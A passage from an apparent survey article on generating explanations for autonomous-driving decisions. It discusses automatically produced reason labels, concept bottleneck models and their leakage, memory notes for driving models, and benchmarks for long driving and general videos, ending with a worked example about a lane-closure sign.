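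Reinforcement learning can make up for some bad labels, depending on what it rewards. In *WorkDrive*, the reward compares the named manoeuvre with the planned path and doesn't use the written reasons. In the version with the object list, the gap between the models trained on labels from the weaker VLM and from GPT-5.2 was 0.57 pixels before reinforcement learning and 0.13 pixels afterwards.

Alpamayo-R1's reward for reasoning is more exposed to bad labels because its critic compares the model's reasoning with the label in the dataset. If that label wrongly gives a traffic light as the reason, a model that correctly names the pedestrian may get a lower score. The critic could detect the error from the images, but it is instructed to grade how well the model's reason matches the label.

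### Whether imperfect labels are good enough

NVIDIA replies to these objections that labels don't have to be perfect to be useful. People disagree about causes in complicated traffic, so it is unclear what a score of 100% would mean. The company argues that the main value of automatic labels is their number, which lets the model learn from a much wider range of situations.

The driving results support this. Alpamayo-R1 planned better paths after training on reasons that were mostly generated automatically. The models in *Poutine* and *WorkDrive* also improved, although their labels came from different VLMs and were produced with different safeguards. All three results would be hard to explain if the labels were mostly noise.

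But better driving is weak evidence that the reasons are right. The labels also name the manoeuvre, which accounts for most of the reduction in path error in *WorkDrive* and part of the gain for Alpamayo-R1. "Slow down because a pedestrian is crossing" can teach a model to slow down at the right moment even if the driver was responding to the car ahead. That label is good enough for a developer who only wants a better path, but a passenger or an accident investigator needs the correct reason. In the difficult scenes of the controlled test, at least 29% of the reasons contained a severe invention.

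## Explaining a sequence with automatically chosen concepts

A model that writes free text can mention a road sign that isn't there. One way to limit such errors is to give the model a fixed list of concepts, such as "a pedestrian crossing", and have it score how well each one matches the current image. In a concept bottleneck, the model predicts the driving decision from these scores alone, so the scores serve as the explanation and nobody has to write one for each video. The model can't mention anything outside the list, but it can still give a high score to a concept that doesn't match the image.

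Most work on concept bottlenecks had dealt with single images when Echterhoff and colleagues applied the idea to one-minute driving sequences in 2023.

### From a list of phrases to a prediction

Their system works in four steps:

1. **Build the list.** The team asked GPT-3.5 for scenes that could occur in traffic, first in general and then by topic, such as weather or lane changes. They added phrases adapted from the scene descriptions in nuScenes and removed duplicates by hand. This left 643 concepts, each starting with "a photo of".
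2. **Score each frame.** CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, converts the image and each phrase into lists of numbers. The system then calculates how similar the lists are.
3. **Read the sequence.** A Longformer, a network designed for long inputs, receives the scores for 240 frames, four for each second. It also receives the car's past speed, steering angle and distance to the car ahead.
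4. **Predict.** A small network turns the Longformer's output into a steering angle or a distance to the car ahead. The car's own sensors recorded the correct values, so this step needs no human labels.

The score in the second step is the cosine similarity between image *x* and phrase *s*,

sim(*x*, *s*) = *g*(*x*) · *h*(*s*) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*h*(*s*)‖),

where *g*(*x*) and *h*(*s*) are CLIP's lists of numbers for the image and the phrase, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list when treated as a vector. CLIP's lists have 512 numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the image of the crossing becomes (2, 1, 2), which has a length of 3, and three phrases become lists of the same length:

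| Phrase | List | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "a car ahead in close proximity" | (2, 2, 1) | (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89 |
| "a pedestrian crossing" | (2, −1, 2) | (4 − 1 + 4) / 9 = 0.78 |
| "driving at night" | (−1, 2, 2) | (−2 + 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44 |

The explanation for this frame would list the car first and the pedestrian second. A similarity of 0.78 is not a 78% probability that someone is crossing, and a person waiting at the kerb might produce nearly the same score.

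The Longformer reduces the computation needed for long sequences. A standard transformer compares every frame with every other, which takes 57,600 comparisons for 240 frames. The Longformer compares each frame only with those in an eight-frame window, or two seconds of driving, which takes 1,920. One extra token is connected to all the frames and collects information from the whole minute. Not counting that token's comparisons, half an hour of driving would take 57,600, the same as one minute in a standard transformer, so computation is not the main obstacle to longer sequences.

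### Mixed results

Echterhoff and colleagues tested the system on part of Comma2k19, a dataset of mostly motorway commutes in the San Francisco Bay Area. They also gave the Longformer ordinary image features, which are numbers not tied to named concepts, and compared the results with GapFormer, an earlier model for adaptive cruise control. The table shows mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

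| Model | Distance error | Steering error |
|---|---|---|
| 643 concept scores + Longformer | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| ResNet image features + Longformer | 3.79 | 0.03 |
| CLIP image features + Longformer | 7.95 | 0.03 |
| ResNet features and concept scores + Longformer | 2.43 | 0.37 |
| ResNet image features + GapFormer | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The concept scores predicted distance much better than the ResNet features did, though not as well as GapFormer. Their steering error was more than 20 times that of the ResNet features. The paper describes the concept model as competitive, which is reasonable for distance but not for steering.

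It is hard to attribute the concept scores' advantage over CLIP features to the meaning of the concepts. The system calculates the scores from CLIP's image features, so they can't contain more information about the image than those features do. The phrases may bring out the useful information, but some of the improvement probably comes from how well each version happened to train. Adding ResNet features to the concept scores more than doubled the distance error, which also suggests unstable training.

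The team then drew smaller sets of concepts at random from the full list:

| Number of concepts | Distance error, Comma2k19 | Steering error, Comma2k19 | Distance error, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.48 | 0.38 | 1.85 |
| 48 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 4.01 |
| 643 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 4.21 |

A random set of 100 concepts beat the full list of 643 on every measure, and even beat GapFormer on distance. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that many of the concepts are nearly identical, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk". Others, such as particular road signs, may be too small to make out in images of 224 by 224 pixels.

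These reasons don't explain why the error is 0.02 with 48 concepts but 4.01 with 300. If the unit is metres, 0.02 is two centimetres, which is implausibly accurate for an estimate from a small image and 48 phrases. The sensor history may explain more of this accuracy, because the previous distance to the car ahead usually predicts the next one well.

That history also bypasses the concepts, so the system is not strictly a bottleneck. The paper reports no version without the history, so we cannot tell how much the concepts contributed. Other inputs can outweigh the image. In the small driving model that Gagvani and colleagues studied, the route instruction directly accounted for 26.1% of the variation in internal features, and past motion for 24.0%. The image directly accounted for 14.3%, or about a third when its combined effects with the other inputs are included.

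### Whether the concepts fit the scene

People helped make the list of concepts, but the descriptions they wrote may not be necessary. Echterhoff and colleagues compared 270 concepts from GPT-3.5 with 270 from the nuScenes descriptions, and the GPT-3.5 set had about half the distance error on Comma2k19 (0.89 against 1.77). A list made without the descriptions would still need a person or a program to remove duplicates.

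To check the explanations, the team showed crowdworkers short videos with the three concepts that appeared most often among the top ten over 20 frames. Three workers judged each video. By majority vote, at least one of the three concepts was right in 94% of cases for nuScenes and 90% for Comma2k19. Individual ratings were less favourable:

| Concepts judged correct | nuScenes | Comma2k19 |
|---|---|---|
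| None | 9% | 15% |
| One | 30% | 32% |
| Two | 38% | 34% |
| All three | 23% | 19% |

On average, workers accepted about 58% of the concepts for nuScenes and 52% for Comma2k19. A passenger shown three concepts would therefore usually see at least one wrong one. The standard was also lenient, since "a car driving on a highway" is correct for most of Comma2k19 but explains very little.

The team also compared the concepts with the nuScenes scene descriptions and counted a scene as explained if its concepts and description shared content words. The top three concepts explained 81% of scenes by this measure, but some of the concepts were taken from nuScenes descriptions, which accounts for part of the overlap.

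Neither test covers the system's main task of explaining why the gap to the car ahead changed. The concepts associated with short gaps included "vehicles in close and medium proximity", which nearly restates that the gap is short. If a driver decides to follow more closely, the car ahead fills more of the image and the concept's score should rise, just as it would if another car had cut in. Concepts such as "at night", which was associated with long gaps, are more informative because they describe something other than the gap.

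Echterhoff and colleagues propose using the Longformer's attention, the weight it gives each moment, to decide when to show an explanation. In their three supporting examples, attention dropped during a lane change and rose when the car passed a trailer and when it reached a junction in the rain. If both rises and drops count as signals, almost any event could seem to confirm the idea, and the paper doesn't report how often attention changed when nothing important happened. It is also unclear which car changed lanes, because it was the recording car according to the text but the car ahead according to the caption.

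### What the scores contain besides their names

A score labelled "a pedestrian crossing" may contain information unrelated to pedestrians, a problem called leakage. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, showed how severe leakage can be by classifying photographs of 200 bird species from CLIP similarity scores between each photograph and a set of phrases. With 512 phrases, random English words worked as well as GPT-3's descriptions of birds, but with 64 they did much worse.

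The likely reason is geometric. CLIP represents an image as 512 numbers, and random phrases point in nearly unrelated directions in that space. An image's similarities to 512 such phrases therefore preserve almost everything in its CLIP features, whatever the phrases mean. A later network can then recover the information it needs from the similarities alone.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this result. Suppose a simple linear predictor with weights *w* works directly on *d* image features. Replace the features with *k* random combinations of them, and the best linear predictor on those has an expected squared error, relative to the original, of

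*E*(*k*) ≤ λ (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖² for *k* < *d*, and *E*(*k*) = 0 for *k* ≥ *d*,

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 643 concepts and 512 features, the error would be zero, so random combinations would lose nothing. With 100 concepts, the upper limit falls by only about 20%, which generally leaves less room for hidden information.

The theorem means that accurate predictions are no evidence that the scores match their names. It doesn't prove that the driving concepts leak, because real phrases are not random and many of the 643 are close to each other. Training the same system on random words would test for leakage more directly. Echterhoff and colleagues report no such test, although two of them, An Yan and Julian McAuley, also worked on the bird study.

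Concept scores can be misleading even when a model predicts only from them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used the same bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. A classifier given people's concept labels for each image identified 37.5% of the species correctly, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. But when the team restricted a concept model to small image patches, the accuracy recoverable from its scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the information had come from elsewhere in the picture. Even the patch-based scores for wings and tails often relied on the bird's head.

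The driving equivalent would be a pedestrian score that responds to crosswalk stripes. It would usually be right, because pedestrians and stripes tend to appear together, but it would miss someone stepping out between parked cars.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes measuring leakage by training one simple classifier on true concept labels and another on the model's scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the labels do, they contain information beyond the concepts. For driving, a person or an automatic system would have to label which concepts are present in each frame.

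*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava et al.) counts a concept as present only if an object detector finds it in the image and draws a box around it, which removes phrases such as "loud music". It also limits how many concepts contribute to each decision, to about five in its main comparison. In a master's thesis, *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, Peng (2025) applied a similar labelling method to an existing driving model, using software that locates and outlines objects. Accuracy stayed similar or improved, and changing the list of concepts required no new manual labelling.

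### Returning to human explanations

*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* avoids the problem of automatic names by having people choose the explanations in its dataset, DAAD-X. The paper argues that a concept bottleneck needs reasons that recur in the same form, which the free sentences of BDD-X don't provide. DAAD-X therefore uses fixed statements for its 1,568 clips, each 7 to 15 seconds long. Some combinations of maneuver and statement are very rare. For example, only two right turns have the statement that the car is nearing an intersection with a green light.

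The paper's video concept bottleneck model predicts a manoeuvre, such as a left turn, before it happens. It combines video of the road with video of where the driver is looking and groups similar features across frames. It uses these groups to score the 17 statements about the car and the road, then uses the scores to predict one of seven manoeuvres. A weight λ sets how much the statements count in training, as in the network of Xu and colleagues.

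| λ | Manoeuvre accuracy | Statement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.14% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 74.28% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 73.21% | 28.31% |
| 1 | 70.35% | 30.00% |

When λ is zero, nothing in training ties the scores to their statements, yet the model predicts manoeuvres almost as well as it does with meaningful scores. The 17 scores can carry the information needed for prediction even if their names are wrong. Unlike the Longformer with its sensor history, this model had to pass everything through the scores, but that did not make the names accurate.

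At the team's preferred setting (0.5), the model predicted the manoeuvre correctly far more often than the statements. If a clip counts as correctly explained only when all its statements are right, the model predicted the right manoeuvre but gave an incomplete or wrong explanation in at least 45% of clips.

The model also depends heavily on the driver's gaze. In one comparison, statement accuracy was 8.77% without gaze data and 26.42% when the model received the part of the image around the driver's point of gaze. A self-driving car has no driver whose gaze could narrow down the causes, so the method would probably explain the car's decisions less well.

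### Finding concepts in general video

*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) presents MoTIF, a method for general video that chooses its concepts with much less human help. People provide only the names of the activities in the training videos, such as making a sandwich. A VLM receives sections of these videos with the activity's name and proposes relevant objects and actions. Software then removes any phrase whose similarity to another exceeds 0.9, a step that Echterhoff and colleagues did by hand.

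For driving, a program could supply those names, because NVIDIA's labelling software already identifies manoeuvres from recorded motion. Telling the VLM which manoeuvre occurred could lead it to propose causes that weren't there, as happened when a VLM explained driving after receiving the car's future path. This would do less harm here, because the VLM only contributes to a vocabulary and the system scores each new video separately. Knab and colleagues have not tested whether a vocabulary from one field works in another.

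MoTIF divides a video into short windows and scores each against the concepts. For each concept, it then relates the score in one window to the scores for the same concept in other windows. The points for activity *k* in window *t* are a weighted sum,

points(*k*, *t*) = Σ *W*(*k*, *c*) · *Z*(*t*, *c*) + *b*(*k*),

where *Z* is the processed score for concept *c*, *W* is its weight and *b* is a constant. If "bread" has a score of 2 and a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 points for making a sandwich. The explanation can therefore list how much each concept contributed and when, whereas Echterhoff and colleagues list the concepts most similar to the image, whether or not the Longformer used them.

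Tracking concepts over time helped most with cooking videos, which have several stages. MoTIF identified 87.5% of the activities in these videos correctly, compared with 75.8% for a version that averages the concept scores over the whole video. On videos that require finer distinctions, such as between scooping something up and pretending to, MoTIF's accuracy was about 40%, while a strong model without concepts reached 76.8%.

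Knab and colleagues also tested whether the order of events matters by shuffling the frames. On artificial sequences that differ only in order, shuffling reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 21.1%, about the level of guessing. On the cooking videos, it reduced accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so the objects alone were nearly enough to identify the activity. Order matters more when explaining driving, as the problem of future leakage shows.

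The best evidence that MoTIF uses its concepts is that removing the most influential ones changes its predictions. Removing the top four left only 2.8% of predictions for the cooking videos unchanged, compared with 90.9% for four random concepts. People could also correct 80% of 30 selected mistakes by editing the scores of up to four concepts throughout the video. These results show that the scores affect the prediction, but they don't test whether each score responds to the thing it is named after, such as bread.

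### Why active concepts are not yet causes

A concept can be present without affecting the decision. Motzkus and Bernhard measure both how active an internal feature is and how much it contributes to the score of the chosen path. The two measures ranked features considerably differently. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight on. A list of active concepts would have included the markings without showing that they counted towards a different manoeuvre.

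A concept can also affect the decision for a poor reason. In the same driving model, features for a car ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a car close in front often means that traffic is waiting at a light. "Car ahead" would explain that score faithfully and also reveal a fault, since a car ahead is weak evidence of whether the light is red.

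Switching features off gives stronger evidence. When Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three features that seemed harmful, the overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The car kept to the road better and had fewer collisions, but made less progress. This confirms that the three features together influence driving, but not that a person would name each one correctly. Whether a named concept is the real reason for a decision is also a question for CW-Net, the concept-based system that Kenny and colleagues tested on the road.

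An explanation of a sequence also needs links between concepts, like the because-of links in *CASCADE*. At the crossing, MoTIF could track "pedestrian" and "brake lights" over time and add up their contributions, but it keeps their histories almost entirely separate so that people can see what each one contributed. Allowing the concepts to interact raised accuracy by up to 10.1 percentage points on the video set with the finest distinctions, but made it harder to trace a prediction to individual concepts. Neither version would produce an explanation that the pedestrian made the car ahead brake.

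## Joining short explanations into an account of a longer drive

The methods described so far explain one action or clip at a time, so the reader has to work out which events in a long drive mattered and how they were connected. Researchers have begun to give models some record of earlier events, but in driving it usually covers only ten to twenty seconds.

### Why explanations cover seconds

Part of the reason is that researchers store driving data in short clips. NVIDIA's public dataset contains about 1,700 hours of driving, but *DriveWAM* (2026), which presents a driving model trained on it, reports that the dataset is split into 306,152 clips of 20 seconds each. Each clip omits any cause that occurred before it began.

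Images are also expensive to process. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*, give the example of a VLA with four cameras that each supply ten images a second, at 200 tokens per image. The number of tokens is then

4 cameras × 10 images per second × 200 tokens × length in seconds.

In a standard transformer, ten times as many tokens require about 100 times as many comparisons.

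| Length of driving | Tokens | Comparisons, relative to 0.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 3,200 | 1 |
| 4 seconds | 32,000 | 100 |
| 1 minute | 480,000 | 22,500 |
| 30 minutes | 14,400,000 | 20,250,000 |

A model that has to update its path ten times a second can't process a minute of images each time. A system that writes its account after the drive has more time and can use fewer images. One camera at two images a second produces 24,000 tokens a minute, or 720,000 for half an hour. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels five metres between images. Most events would still appear in several images, but a small road sign might be legible in only one or two.

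### What a long account needs

A system first has to find the decisions in the recording. NVIDIA's labelling software does this by looking for changes in the car's motion. *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a network that learns to group neighbouring video frames into events. The network predicts when each event starts and ends, then captions it. Either method can produce a timeline.

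The system then has to choose what to mention, which depends on the reader. *Tiresias* (2026), a benchmark for planning routes from language, includes instructions for describing a driven path in three styles. The concise style lists the main manoeuvres, the landmark style links each one to a landmark such as a junction or a petrol station, and the intricate style describes the whole scene in order. A passenger might prefer the landmark style, while an investigator would need more detail.

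The intricate style also requires a "natural cause" for every stop, such as a red light, yielding or congestion. This makes the text read well, but it pushes the model to give a cause even when the images don't show one.

One account can serve several readers if it has more than one level of detail. *EgoCaptioner* (2026), which deals with videos from body-worn cameras, starts with an overview of the setting and the activity. It then divides the video into timed, non-overlapping events, and each event into steps. For a drive, the overview could mention the ten-minute delay, and the events could show where it arose.

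Choosing well also depends on knowing how the events connect. The graphs that Schmalfuss and colleagues collected contain chains of causes, but only within 20 seconds. Over a whole drive, the system has to link a decision to something that may have left the camera's view minutes earlier.

Finally, the account has to be consistent. If the car stops for a cyclist and later passes the same cyclist, the two sentences should make clear that they describe the same person.

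### Describing segments and reasoning over the text

*From Segments to Scenes* (Cannons, Alvar and colleagues, 2026) introduces Temporal Understanding in Autonomous Driving (TAD), a benchmark that tests how well VLMs follow events in driving videos. It has 5,861 questions about 150 nuScenes videos. Annotators labelled vehicles' actions in segments of about five seconds, choosing from eight options such as "stopping" and "changing lanes to the left". Software turned these labels into questions, which people then checked.

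TAD's long videos last about 20 seconds, although the team describes it as covering both short and long footage. Three quarters of the questions (4,390) are only about what a vehicle does within one segment. The remaining 1,471 are about the whole video, for example which of two actions came first or how long the car was stopped. None are about why anything happened, since the labels contain no causes.

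Scene-CoT, one of the team's two methods, turns the video into text before answering:

1. It cuts the video into five-second segments that overlap by about half, and takes four images from each.
2. For each segment, a VLM describes the scene, the car's own motion and the motion of nearby vehicles, then condenses the motions into a short structured summary.
3. A language model receives the descriptions and summaries in order, along with the question, and answers without seeing any images.

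This method is close to the obvious way to explain a long drive, which is to explain each part and have a language model join the explanations. The table shows its average accuracy in per cent. The last column is for the team's other method, TCogMap, which keeps the images and adds labels for the car's motion.

| Model | Images only | Scene-CoT | TCogMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 44.46 | 48.71 | 62.18 |
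| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 55.20 | 48.78 | 63.84 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 50.51 | 51.92 | 61.45 |
| InternVL3, 38 billion | 56.49 | 53.95 | 65.66 |
| RoboTron, trained on driving | 42.58 | 48.71 | 51.64 |
| Cosmos-Reason, trained on driving | 41.21 | 49.41 | 52.59 |

People answered a tenth of the questions and scored 74.72%, while guessing would score 34.37%. Each of the seven question types counts equally in the average, although one has 2,604 questions and another only 80. The human score for the smallest type therefore comes from about eight questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

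Scene-CoT helped the smaller models and those trained on driving, but lowered the scores of the larger general-purpose ones. Cannons and colleagues suggest that large models' internal representations of the video already suit these questions better than written descriptions do. Scene-CoT's design may also contribute to the drop, because a text model with 14 billion parameters gives the final answer whichever VLM wrote the descriptions, and it can't recover details the VLM left out.

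### Labels computed from the car's path

TCogMap relies on the fact that a car records its own position, so nobody has to infer its motion from the images. A short program assigns one label to each five-second segment:

1. Calculate the speed between each pair of neighbouring positions. If more than half of the speeds are below 0.2 m/s, the label is "stopped".
2. Otherwise, compare the car's heading at the start and end. If it changed by more than 10 degrees, the label is "turn left" or "turn right".
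3. Otherwise, calculate the average sideways and forward speeds. If they exceed 0.4 m/s and 1.0 m/s, the label is a lane change.
4. Otherwise, compare the first and last speeds. A rise from below 1.0 m/s to above 1.5 m/s means "starting", and a fall from above 1.5 m/s to below 1.0 m/s means "stopping".
5. In all other cases, the label is "straight".

The VLM receives each label as a sentence that specifies which images the label applies to. With the smallest Qwen model, this raised accuracy from 44.46% to 62.18%, which the team reports as its largest gain (17.72 percentage points). Giving the same model the recorded positions as plain numbers barely changed its score, so the improvement came from turning the numbers into words.

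In another test, with the smaller InternVL3 model, labels without images produced better answers than images alone on five of the seven question types. This result reflects the choice of questions as much as the method, because many of the questions are about what the car did, and the labels practically contain the answer. Accuracy rose by 13.02 points on questions about the car itself and by 4.57 points on questions about other vehicles.

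TCogMap produces the action description for an explanation without human annotation, but its rules are coarse. A car that slows from 10 to 2 m/s for a pedestrian and then speeds up again counts as going straight throughout, and a bend in the road can count as a turn. The labels also don't include causes, so the VLM still has to find those in the images.

### Notes that become input

AD-Memo, the system that Yan, Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, writes its record during the drive. It uses a 2-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo 2 with one camera. Every 0.4 seconds, the model receives the latest four images, the car's recent path and its own earlier notes, then writes a reason, a new note and a trajectory. The notes let the model use information about things that have left the camera's view.

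This matters at an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop and the first to arrive goes first. Once two cars have stopped, the last 0.4 seconds of video don't show which arrived first. A note from five seconds earlier, recording that the car on the left had arrived, shows that it was first.

Notes also use far fewer tokens than images. In general driving they average 29 tokens each, or about 4,400 a minute, less than 1% of the 480,000 in the four-camera example.

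No person wrote the notes that the model learned from. For the all-way stops, software tracked the cars and assigned each one a state such as "arrived at the crossing" or "start moving". For general driving, detectors located the objects, and GPT-5.6 Luna picked the ones that affected the recorded driving and linked them to the car's action in a graph. GPT-5.6 Luna then wrote notes from the graphs and merged them into one continuous record for the clip. Each graph took about ten model calls and 20,000 tokens, and the team made one for every 1.2 seconds of driving. Half an hour of driving would need no annotator's time, but it would take 1,500 graphs and 30 million tokens.

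The merging step is the best evidence so far on how to join short descriptions. The team trained one version of the model on merged notes and another on notes written separately for each moment. GPT-5.6 Luna then answered questions about four-second driving videos from the last image and the notes:

| What GPT-5.6 Luna received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Last image only | 62.6% |
| Last image and separate notes | 60.4% |
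| Last image and merged notes | 67.0% |
| Full video | 70.0% |

The separate notes made the answers worse than having no notes. They were three times as long as the merged notes, because they introduced the same car or pedestrian again each time, and they almost never used words such as "continue" and "remain". In one case, repeated statements that the car was now stopped led GPT-5.6 Luna to answer that the traffic light was red. On a second set of questions, separate notes helped a little, but merged notes still did better. Separate notes can mislead a reader about just four seconds of driving, so a list of separate explanations for a half-hour drive will probably be worse.

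After supervised training, the team used reinforcement learning. The score for a note written at step *j* of *n* is

*G*(*j*) = (1/*n*) · Σₖ *r*(*k*) + 0.5 · *q*, with *k* running from *j* to *n*,

where *r*(*k*) is the reward for the trajectory at step *k*, and *q* is 1 if the model correctly answers a question at the end of the clip and 0 otherwise. The model doesn't receive the question until then, so it has to record anything that might matter. A note gets credit only for what happens after it, which rewards notes for being useful. A false note that happened to improve the path would also score well.

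The team compared AD-Memo with a model that had no notes and with one that received its own earlier reasons as notes. All three had the same training. ADE is the average over six proposed trajectories.

| Test | No notes | Earlier reasons as notes | AD-Memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-way stops, ADE | 1.952 m | 1.906 m | 1.866 m |
| All-way stops, correct answers | 35.3% | 45.9% | 51.7% |
| General driving, ADE | 1.883 m | 1.907 m | 1.864 m |
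| General driving, correct answers | 57.4% | 56.9% | 65.5% |

The middle column shows the results of the simplest way to connect explanations, which is to feed earlier ones back into the model. This helped at all-way stops but had no effect on general driving. Yan, Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to the reasons given, which focus on the car's own action and omit most of the objects on the road. A good explanation of one decision may therefore leave out information needed to explain the next.

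AD-Memo's notes improved the answers much more than the driving. In general driving, they reduced the driving error by about two centimetres. At all-way stops, the quality of the notes was the main limit on answer accuracy: before reinforcement learning, the model answered 46.0% of the questions correctly with its own notes and 89.5% with the automatic reference notes. In general driving, the reference notes raised accuracy only from 65.6% to 67.7%, while GPT-5.6 Luna reached 90.4% with the full video. Either the reference notes also leave out much of what the questions require, or the small model uses them poorly.

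The team aimed for a memory of about ten seconds. They argue that objects on the road come and go quickly while the task stays the same, so it rarely matters whether the car passed a junction a minute ago. Their measurements support this for all-way stops, where two cars never waited together for more than ten seconds.

The evidence is weaker for general driving. Accuracy levelled off at about four seconds of notes, but most of the clips last only about eight seconds, so they can't show whether older notes would help. The team acknowledges that a speed-limit sign can matter for minutes or hours and suggests storing such information separately, but it has not built this store.

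### Progress on general long video

Outside driving, researchers already test models on much longer recordings. In the hour-long track of *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about videos of city walks. The best entry scored 0.780, nearly double the previous year's best. People scored 0.996, and guessing would score about 0.2. The test has only 59 questions on seven videos, so the best entry answered 46 correctly. Both prize-winning teams had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption short segments and then reason over the results, much as Scene-CoT does.

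Newer systems organise the captions so that a model can search them. *VMSA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that builds three records of a video. The first holds captions of short segments, which were 16 seconds long in most of the tests. The second lists what each person or object did and when. The third joins related events into episodes and adds a summary of the whole video. To answer a question, a language model reads the episodes, searches the other two records, and can go back to the video to check a detail.

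The table compares this system with the same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, working without the records.

| Test | Video length | Model alone | With the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME (long) | Tens of minutes | 65.0% | 76.1% |
| LongVideoBench (long) | Tens of minutes | 62.2% | 74.1% |
| LVBench | About an hour | 53.5% | 72.8% |
| EgoLifeQA | A week | 34.0% | 66.8% |
| EgoMemReason | A week | 30.6% | 38.6% |

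These figures aren't comparable with the 0.780 from 2025, because the videos and questions differ. The last row is the most relevant to long drives. According to *EgoMemReason* (2026), its questions require evidence from an average of 5.1 separate segments, reaching back 25.9 hours. Replacing the language model with GPT-5 raised the score only to 41.4%. Systems can now find one relevant moment in a long video fairly reliably, but they can't yet reliably combine several distant ones.

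A question about a long video can still be easy if a single frame answers it. *VideoOdyssey* (2026) therefore measures how much continuous video someone has to watch to answer each question. Its videos average 109 minutes, and the questions that rely on images alone require an average of 16 continuous minutes. Choi and colleagues report a score of 66.4% on those questions. So a system can follow about 15 minutes of continuous activity moderately well, at least when it has the whole recording and a list of possible answers.

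Writing an account is harder than picking an answer and needs different training data. *InternVideo3* (Yan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) produced such data automatically for 379,000 videos averaging 15.8 minutes. Software cut each video where the scene changed, and a strong model captioned the clips. The pipeline merged neighbouring captions into scene summaries, then merged the summaries into one narrative that keeps events in order and refers to each person consistently. It then generated over a million questions from the narratives, 6.9% of them about chains of events.

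### What transfers to driving

Many of these techniques could work on driving recordings that have no human explanations. A VLM can caption a drive in segments, and a language model can merge the captions. Events are easier to locate in a drive than in general video, because the car's log gives the exact time of every stop and turn, whereas a system for general video has to find events in the images.

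Other parts transfer less well to driving. The finished narratives in *InternVideo3* average 96 words, or about six words per minute of video. That may be enough for the plot of a film, but a passenger who asks about a particular stop needs more detail. Following people and objects by appearance may also be harder on the road, where many cars look alike and most are in view for only a few seconds.

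Most of these systems also work on a finished recording, which suits an investigator, but a passenger wants an answer during the trip, when the system has only the drive so far. *StreamArena* (2026) tests this situation with streamed videos of at least an hour, and some of its questions concern past events. *StreamForest* (2025) introduced a comparable test for driving, ODV-Bench, on the grounds that a driving system has to balance long-term memory of events with close attention to the present.

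The largest difference is that the general systems mainly link observations of the same person or object, whereas cause and effect in driving often involve different things, such as a sign and a lane change.

### A sign and a lane change two minutes later

Suppose a system has to explain this three-minute recording of a person driving in the left of two lanes:

- **0:10.** The car passes a sign announcing that the left lane closes after the second set of traffic lights.
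- **1:00.** The car stops at the first set of lights, which are red, and moves off 30 seconds later.
- **2:30.** The driver moves to the right lane. A lorry ahead blocks the view of the closure.
- **2:50.** The lorry turns off, and the barriers across the left lane come into view.

The driver changed lanes because of the sign. A system that explains only the seconds around 2:30 would probably write that the car moved over to pass the lorry. The methods described above would lose the sign at different points:

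| Method | What remains of the sign at 2:30 | Where the link is likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 20-second clips | Nothing | The sign is in the first clip and the lane change in the eighth |
| Scene-CoT | A mention in the text, if the VLM included one | The VLM describes vehicles and their motion, and may omit the sign |
| TCogMap | A few of the 360 images | The labels give the lane change but no cause |
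| AD-Memo | Nothing | The model keeps its last 50 notes, which cover 20 seconds |
| VMSA | Part of a caption that a model can search | The model has to think of looking for a sign |

Scene-CoT would divide the drive into about 71 segments. If one segment's description mentions the sign, the language model receives both the sign and the lane change and could connect them. But the sign has no effect on the driving at 0:10, so the VLM is unlikely to pick it out from the buildings, parked cars and other signs.

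Extending AD-Memo's memory would not be enough either. Keeping every note from 0:10 to 2:30 would take about 10,000 tokens, far fewer than the images use. But the model learned to record things that affect the car's current action, and its training rewarded notes that were useful within clips of a few seconds, so it was not trained to write down a sign that matters two minutes later.

Merging captions step by step has a similar weakness. A summary of the first minute would mention the red light, because the car stopped for it, but omit the sign. A better approach would be to start from the lane change and search backwards for its causes, as the language model in VMSA could do if someone asked about it. To explain the whole drive, the system would have to generate such a question for every important decision.

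A system with the full recording could also base its explanation on something the driver had not yet seen, which is future leakage. The barriers appear at 2:50, and the system could use them to write, correctly, that the lane was closed ahead. If the driver had missed the sign and was really passing the lorry, the system might wrongly give the same explanation.

The answer also changes if a driving model made the decision. If the model receives only the last 0.4 seconds of images and has no other information about the closure, it can't have changed lanes because of the earlier sign. An account that cites the sign would be convincing but unfaithful. For such a model, the correct explanation of a decision late in the drive may be short, because the model retained nothing from earlier.

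### Driving research beyond one minute

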